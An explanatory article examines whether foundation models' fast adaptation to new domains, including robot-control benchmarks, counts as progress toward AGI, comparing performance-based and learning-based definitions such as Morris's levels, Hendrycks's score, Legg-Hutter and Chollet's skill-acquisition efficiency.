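# Does quick adaptation to new domains by foundation models count as progress toward artificial general intelligence?

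## The claim and the terms it uses

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (R&D World) describes it as AI that can match or exceed people at virtually any intellectual task, while *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (Live Science) describes it as AI that can learn and reason as humans do. A domain is a body of tasks and data with its own content and rules, such as radiology, a rare language or an unfamiliar game. Since 2020, foundation models have often done useful work in a new domain after little or no further training. Some researchers and executives see this quick adaptation as progress toward AGI, or as its arrival. Others think it mostly reflects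 how much the training data already contained.

### A language model in charge of a robot

For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work and included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and loading a dishwasher. Each model got five practice episodes per task. The testers then kept only the files the model had written for itself, mostly notes and code, and tested the model on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

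The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and a task that required fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts the nine models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

OpenAI launched the first Astra model that September, emphasizing its coding and computer use, and people later began trying it on robots. Roboticists disagreed about the results. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one large model might well eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton said Astra is too slow, and reacts too poorly to sudden changes, to take over the field.

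The disagreement about general intelligence, unlike the one about robots, is more about what the model already knew and what help it had. An admirer can point out that a model built mainly around text and images learned to play a toy piano with robot hands after five practice runs, then did it again in rooms it had never seen. A sceptic can answer that the public internet is full of robot code and mechanics textbooks. Understanding Robots judged that some of Astra's earlier robot tasks were almost certainly absent from its training data. That is a fair point, but training data can leave out a task and still cover most of the knowledge it requires.

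The help a model gets from other systems also matters. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced while the language model gave directions. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised an already trained controller.

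Results also depend on the choice of tasks. The first Astra briefly topped RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated manipulation tasks. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, by Understanding Robots, found that the model had excelled at tasks needing general knowledge and struggled with those needing precision. A slightly different mix of tasks would have put another model first. In a test called Robots' Last Exam, which Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* covered in late November, nine models controlling a simulated robot body completed none of 16 full workflows. When the testers split the work into short, separate tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80.

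### From one model per task to one model for many

For decades, teams built a separate machine learning system for each task. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) describe how these systems developed. From the 1990s, learning algorithms inferred how to do a task from examples, but for language and images, experts still had to write code that turned raw data into useful features. Around 2010, deep neural networks began to learn those features from the data. Each application still tended to need its own labelled data, and it produced its own model. For example, a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative could not translate a sentence.

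Work on a foundation model has two stages. The first and larger one is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict broad data before it is given a particular task. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This is called self-supervision, because the correct answers come from the text itself. The data can be so broad because nobody has to label it.

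The second stage, adaptation, relies on transfer, which means better performance or faster learning in one domain because of training in another. For example, a model that has learned to predict legal opinions, cooking blogs and Python files has learned much that helps with tasks nobody planned for during training.

### Ways of adapting a model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to describe the task in the prompt. This is called zero-shot use when the prompt contains no worked examples.

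In few-shot use, the user puts a few solved cases in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. Any change in a model's behavior that comes from material in its prompt is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model behaves as before once the examples are removed. Researchers have competing theories of what happens inside the model when in-context learning works.

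A developer can also change the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes or reasoning between steps, and may give it tools such as a code interpreter. This again leaves the weights fixed, but it can greatly affect performance. Laurente-Ticong describes a trial by the robotics evaluator Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new controls that let it adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for another model response, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The humanoid test also relied on the harness, since whatever the models learned in practice was kept only in files that the harness gave back to them.

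Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on data from a particular task or domain. For example, Google researchers made RT-2, an early robot-control model, by training an existing vision-and-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Some variants need less computation, such as low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Test-time training briefly fine-tunes the model on the examples from the task it is about to solve.

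Reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights. The model makes many attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can therefore learn methods that no human demonstrated. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, describes reinforcement learning as a fast-moving addition to fine-tuning on recordings of human operators.

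Developers often combine these methods, which makes claims about them easy to misread. They usually fine-tune a language model and apply reinforcement learning before releasing it. A customer who types one instruction into such a model is using it zero-shot, but its skill may come as much from that later training as from pretraining.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that quick adaptation might be a sign of generality took hold with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted that a person can usually pick up a new language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples, whereas the standard method at the time required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. They wanted systems that could adapt more like people, and tested whether a much larger model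 would come closer. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 for the tasks, but gave it instructions and typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, few-shot GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against a previous best of 68.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, while a smaller model fine-tuned for question answering scored 36.6%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an outside assessment, also reported that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks and lost to them on others. It added that GPT-2, a model of the same family less than a hundredth the size, had mostly lacked few-shot ability. The ability therefore seemed to come with scale, which gave people a reason to expect it to improve in larger models.

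LAMBADA answers are always a single word, however, and an ordinary language model has no information about that limit, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. The examples in the prompt were fill-in-the-blank sentences, which made the format clear. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason the few-shot setting suits the test. The examples may therefore have helped GPT-3 identify the task more than they taught it how to do the task. The paper deliberately leaves open whether in-context learning means learning something new or recognising a pattern from training.

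A year later, Bommasani and a large group of colleagues at Stanford named this class of systems "foundation models". They defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hid the need for adaptation. Their summary describes foundation models as unfinished and generally unfit for direct use. The definition sets no limit on how much adaptation a task may need, and it does not require the task to differ from the training data.

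Usage has since shifted toward models that need no further training. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, focus on models that take an input and a task together and immediately return a prediction. They note that this describes what a model does, not how well it does it, so a model could perform terribly on every task and still qualify. It also doesn't have to handle out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike those it was trained on. A model can therefore be adaptable in this technical sense without being good at new tasks.

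### Three readings of the claim

People who say that quick adaptation "counts toward AGI" can mean quite different things:

1. The progress claim: easier adaptation is evidence that AI is moving toward AGI.
2. The route claim: extending this kind of adaptation is enough to get to AGI.
3. The arrival claim: current models already are AGI.

The progress claim is the least demanding, because it can be true even if AGI also needs something that nobody has invented yet. The route claim is a prediction about a method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to making it in 2026 when he forecast AGI within a couple of years and said that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, as R&D World reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the link between scale and ability is an observed trend, like Moore's law in chip-making, and that trends can end. The arrival claim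 is about the present. Brockman and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both made versions of it in September 2026, but according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test.

One result can support these claims to very different degrees. In Robocurve's test of placing a block in a bowl with a robot arm, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, succeeded 95% of the time. If direct control of a robot arm is a domain these models were not built for, this improvement is decent evidence for the progress claim. It is much weaker evidence for the route claim, since it gives no reason to think that the same development will also fix grasping, which every model had trouble with in the humanoid test. It is almost no evidence for the arrival claim, because a system can be excellent at putting blocks in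 bowls and still lack most of what AGI requires under any definition.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments without giving them instructions. After Astra's record score on the test, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which organises it, spoke of a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns, Live Science reported. The foundation also cautioned that saturating the test does not show that a model is AGI.

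### What a judge has to settle

Someone faced with a claim of this kind, whether about robots or anything else, needs answers to these questions:

1. What does AGI mean in the claim? It may refer to what a system can do, or to its skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill it gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.
2. Was the domain new to the model? Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can make an old task look like a new one.
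3. What did the adaptation cost? Five practice runs is a small number, but a full count also includes computation, the harness and the people who built it.
4. Did the model learn from the material it received, or did that material only call up something it already had?
5. How do models fare in experiments designed to separate these possibilities? Useful ones include unfamiliar languages and altered rules, comparisons with specialist models, and puzzles made to be new.
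6. Does the new skill last? Continual learning means learning from a sequence of experiences so that later performance improves and earlier skills are kept. A page of notes may or may not amount to that.
7. If a model passes on all these counts, is there a sound argument that more of the same leads to general intelligence?

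## Choosing a definition of AGI: what a system can do

Many published definitions of AGI are based on performance, meaning which tasks a system can do and how well it does them compared with people. Under these definitions, quick adaptation matters mostly as a way to reach that performance. A model that reaches a human standard after three examples gets the same credit as one that needed ten thousand. Adaptation earns credit of its own only if learning is one of the abilities scored, and the definitions differ a lot in how much weight they give learning.

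### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a scale in place of a single finish line. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, modelled it on the levels that carmakers use for self-driving. It has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A system counts as either narrow, with a clearly limited set of tasks, or general, with a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The performance levels are:

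- Level 0, No AI: ordinary software such as a calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

From Level 2 upward, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, Level 5 as a narrow system. They rated the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT and Bard, Level 1 as general systems, or "Emerging AGI". These chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other things, including mathematics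 and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI best matched many older ideas of AGI. According to Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, a 2025 update of the paper still put models at Emerging.

Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. But they propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks one should contain and whether a system must pass any particular task, such as learning a skill, to reach a level. A fast learner therefore gets some credit for breadth, but the amount is undefined. Learning quickly also does not raise a system's level by itself. A model that learned a hundred unfamiliar games from a few examples each, but played them all like a beginner, would still be at Level 1.

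Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, partly because they could pick up tasks from zero-shot or few-shot prompts. Morris and colleagues answered that generality also needs a standard of performance, and that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough. Agüera y Arcas still held his view in September 2026, when he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The two camps largely agree about what the 2023 models could do but disagree about whether the word "general" implies a minimum standard. If it doesn't, the claim that AGI has arrived became true years ago, but it is also much less informative.

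Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed replacing the two-way split between narrow and general with five grades of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, these grades depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. A graded scale would better suit the claim that quick adaptation is progress, because a model that adapts to several new domains can move up it, whereas the original scale would label the model "general" both before and after. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how well various definitions could settle disputes about AGI, finds that the original framework also lacks a fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the company that wrote it.

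### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a much more specific list of abilities. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. It has ten components worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. The published scores, in percentage points, are:

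| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning includes an item called Adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. In its example, the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, a person sorts cards and is told only whether each choice was right. Adaptation is worth 1 point out of 100. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so it contributed nothing to GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4. Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is worth another 4 points, of which GPT-5 got 2. Even if both items count as quick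 adaptation, they make up only 5 of the 100 points.

Long-term memory storage, which models of that generation lacked, accounts for 10 points, more than the Adaptation item. A system that is perfect on the other nine components but stores nothing would score 90, while a system that failed only the Adaptation item would score 99. Suppose a new version of the first system learns an unfamiliar game in three attempts instead of thirty but still forgets it when the session ends. It would still score 90, because the old version already had full marks for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues use the 90% case to warn that a high total can hide a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten components.

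There are no published scores for the models of late 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a model more than a year old. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory once it had suitable software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100%. In a note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, put a 50% chance on a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A score of 95% requires at least half the points for memory storage, so the forecast depends on real progress on retention.

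### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind paper, gives learning a larger place. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks. Learning covers forming concepts, linking events, responding to rewards, watching others, practising a skill and picking up languages.

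Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would score a system on each of ten faculties by the percentage of people it outperforms. The ten scores stay separate, so a high score for knowledge cannot make up for a low one for learning. They argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. A system that learns poorly would therefore fail this test, whereas it would lose only a few points from the Hendrycks total. A system that learns very fast would still need to do well on the other nine faculties.

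The paper also distinguishes learning from memory. A system that cannot take in a new fact fails at learning, while one that takes it in but later loses it fails at memory. A model could therefore do well on learning because of its in-context learning, but badly on memory. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and say that truly adaptive systems should also retain new skills over time.

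So far the paper offers only a plan for measurement, with profiles of three hypothetical systems and no scores for real ones. It also reports large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Google DeepMind has announced a $200,000 contest for outside researchers to build better tests (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Learning is the faculty closest to the claim about quick adaptation, but for now it is one of the hardest to score.

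Researchers also differ on how to treat the harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that better software then makes a model seem more intelligent, as a calculator might a person. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such aids, and describe very long prompts and document search as workarounds that can hide a lack of memory. The notes that language models wrote while practising with the simulated humanoid could therefore count as part of an adaptive system on the first view, or as a substitute for memory on the second.

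### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested a similar "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson also favoured building general systems that people could teach to do any of those jobs, but his test counts only the jobs machines can do, however much teaching they need.

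Quick adaptation matters under these definitions because many jobs require knowledge specific to the employer. A new accountant has to learn an employer's software, clients and habits, and a system that could not do this would fail at a large share of jobs even with excellent general accounting skills. But slower methods can count just as much. If a company spends a year training a model for accountancy and the model then outperforms accountants, it has met the standard for that job.

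Morris and colleagues object that the charter's wording leaves out abilities with no clear market value. It may also require a system to be in use, which laws or customs can prevent regardless of what the system can do. They place the charter's threshold at about Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent, so one reader could consider a model AGI while another considers it well short.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 publicly tested the charter's definition of AGI. Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Tech Trenches noted that the launch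 materials did not show how the model met the charter's definition, and quoted Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on economic work.

For several years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how these terms changed. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a later agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only by developing systems able to earn the maximum profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI said its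 revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so.

That link ended on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that their total would be capped. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know what the companies owe each other. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

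Profit is a poor measure of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A system with one valuable skill could pass a profit test, while a system that adapted very well but never found customers would fail. Jensen Huang's remark in March 2026 that AGI was already here has the same weakness. According to Kahn, Huang was answering a podcast host who had asked about AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, and he said the company need not stay that valuable. In the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

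### Training on one task after another

The main objection to performance definitions is that a model can score higher without getting better at learning. A developer could train it on data about tax returns, then X-rays, then contract law, and its score would rise each time. Kriuk (2026) makes a version of this argument about foundation models in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, saying that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk accepts that these models cover an enormous range of tasks, but objects that people still choose the prompts, the fine-tuning settings and the documents a model can search, so adapting the model remains partly human work.

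Kriuk also objects that a large language model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem, for example by becoming a decision tree. This objection is less convincing, because a model with a code interpreter can write and run a decision tree, and people solve many kinds of problems without restructuring their brains.

Defenders of performance definitions reply that users care much more about what a system can do than how it learned to do it. A hospital that needs accurate readings of X-rays gains nothing if the model learned from fifty scans instead of five million. Morris and colleagues add that capabilities are easier to measure than inner processes and matter more for a system's effects on the world. Breadth may also require less training than critics assume, because developers do not have to train a model on every task separately. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their case on models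 doing things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

The reply is strong when the user knows the tasks in advance, but weaker when the user wants a system to handle whatever comes up, because nobody can list all those tasks for a developer to train on. Morris and colleagues accept this, and want testers to keep adding new tasks to any AGI benchmark. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers.

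Private or reworded questions do not stop a developer from training on the general type of task. A model could practise on a million card-sorting puzzles and then easily pass a private one. To rule that out, testers need kinds of tasks that did not exist when training ended. A performance test that uses such tasks is also largely a test of learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet considers the proper measure of intelligence.

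## Choosing a definition of AGI: how well a system learns

Definitions based on learning take into account how a system gains its skills, so a fast learner can rank above a slow one that ends up equally skilled. Researchers who use these definitions disagree about which tasks count and how to treat a system's prior knowledge. The treatment of prior knowledge matters a lot for foundation models, which start every new task already knowing a great deal.

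### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
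- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
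- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights. The choice of weights matters because a high score is informative only if simple environments resemble the ones people care about.

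To score well, an agent has to learn, because the same rule π must work in every environment and the agent isn't told which one it is in. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one is right in only 18% of rounds, while guessing two is right in 81%. To do well with both pairs of coins, an agent has to notice the bias and change its guess.

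Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, therefore gets a very low score. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which actions led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

Speed counts only to the extent that delay reduces total reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds, they are 900 and 936, so the slower starter is ahead. In the formula, how much early rewards matter compared with later ones depends on the environment.

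Universal intelligence explains why a capable agent has to adapt, but its formula also has no term for what the agent knew at the start. A language model's knowledge from pretraining would therefore count the same as a skill it learned during the test.

No one can calculate the score either. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and no general procedure can find K. A programmer can show that a short program describes an environment, but can't always rule out a shorter one, because some candidates may run forever and no general test identifies them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical approximation, which necessarily gives up some of the definition's scope. Legg and Hutter also didn't know how high a human would score, but they suspected that people might do worse than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain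 is set up to process information from the human senses.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can use either one to raise a system's skill. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

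Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a system that has to reach a set standard on each task, the formula is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ [p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks under consideration, such as those people can learn.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on succeeding at the task.
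- θ is the skill level that counts as success.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of practice situations, responses and feedback. The sum covers every curriculum that gets the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- GD is generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It measures how much of a good solution is still missing even with the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly.
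- P is priors, the share of the shortest good solution that the system already contains before practice, also from 0 to 1.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured against the length of that solution.

Generalization difficulty (GD) reflects the difference between a rule that fits past cases and one that will work on future ones. In Chollet's example, a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the next case is −0.1 and is labeled "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. When the shortest rule that fits the practice cases is good enough for the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

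Suppose three systems each learn an unfamiliar board game from a single curriculum, and all reach a skill of 0.8. The task value is 1 for each system. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice episodes | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
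| Score: 0.8 × GD / (P + E) | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

The fast learner scores 100 times as much as the slow one, not 1,000 times as the episode counts might suggest, because E measures information rather than episodes. A slow learner needs the same lesson repeatedly, and each repetition counts as experience until it has learned the lesson. Once a fast learner has learned a lesson, further repetitions add nothing to its total experience.

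The prepared model also needed only 10 episodes, but it gets a fifth of the fast learner's score. Its priors and experience also total 1.0, so the difference comes from the numerator. The model started with 90% of the solution, which left at most 10% for it to work out. A foundation model whose training data covered similar games could be in this position, and counting only practice episodes would make it look as good as the fast learner.

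Where pretraining belongs in the formula depends on which system is being tested. It belongs in P if the system is the finished foundation model, and in E if the system is the training procedure that produced the model. The calculation has to include pretraining either way, but nobody can do that calculation exactly, because P, E and GD all depend on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's weights do.

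Chollet recommends comparing systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, to see which needs less experience to reach the same skill. For comparisons with people, he wants tests that assume only the basic knowledge humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Applied strictly, this rule excludes language models trained on large amounts of internet text.

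A workable version measures the part that testers can observe. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes counting the actions a player takes to finish each level of an unfamiliar game and comparing that with the human count. Only a player's first run counts. The result is a fair estimate of how much experience the player used. The test doesn't measure priors, and relies on the design of the games to make them matter less.

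*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, since most people would count a retired surgeon's knowledge as part of her intelligence even if she now learns slowly. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he mentions that evaluators might also want to count computation, energy, time or risk. Still, his formula gives a precise reason to distrust a claim based only on a small number of examples.

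### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In the newest of these proposals, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also value learning but drop the word "general". They sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI can *learn* to do tasks or can already *do* them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

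On the first axis, they choose learning because the list of tasks a system might have to do is endless, but a tester can measure how quickly it learns a new one. They place Legg and Hutter on the "do" side, which is fair in one respect, because universal intelligence measures success regardless of how the agent achieves it.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling such intelligence general. They also object to using human performance as the main benchmark, because a system can pass human level without imitating people.

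Unlike Chollet's formula, the speed measure can't distinguish the fast learner from the prepared model in the board game example, because both needed 10 episodes. SAI also sets no minimum speed, so a system that needed a decade to master each task could arguably satisfy the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize other definitions as impossible to assess, but they leave "useful" undefined, so a tester still has to decide which tasks outside the human range belong in the test.

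### Are humans general?

The argument for SAI depends on the view that human intelligence is specialized. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, say that evolution shaped people for a narrow set of survival tasks. Walking feels easier to people than chess, but it is harder for computers. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues think people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun said in an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess.

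Chollet offers better evidence for the same view. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle to in three, and can't in four. These tasks show a limit on what people can learn well, whereas Carlsen's losses show only a limit on how well a person can play a game that people can learn.

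LeCun had already made the case on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that a general system is one whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an idealized computer) could. He thought brains and foundation models both come close to this. He also gave more weight to people having invented chess than to their playing it imperfectly.

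Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that theoretical ability is a weak standard. An old laptop with enough storage also comes close to a Turing machine, and being able to learn something eventually has little to do with learning it quickly. Hassabis himself seems to require more. If foundation models are approximate Turing machines, they already meet the theoretical standard, yet in January 2026 he called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

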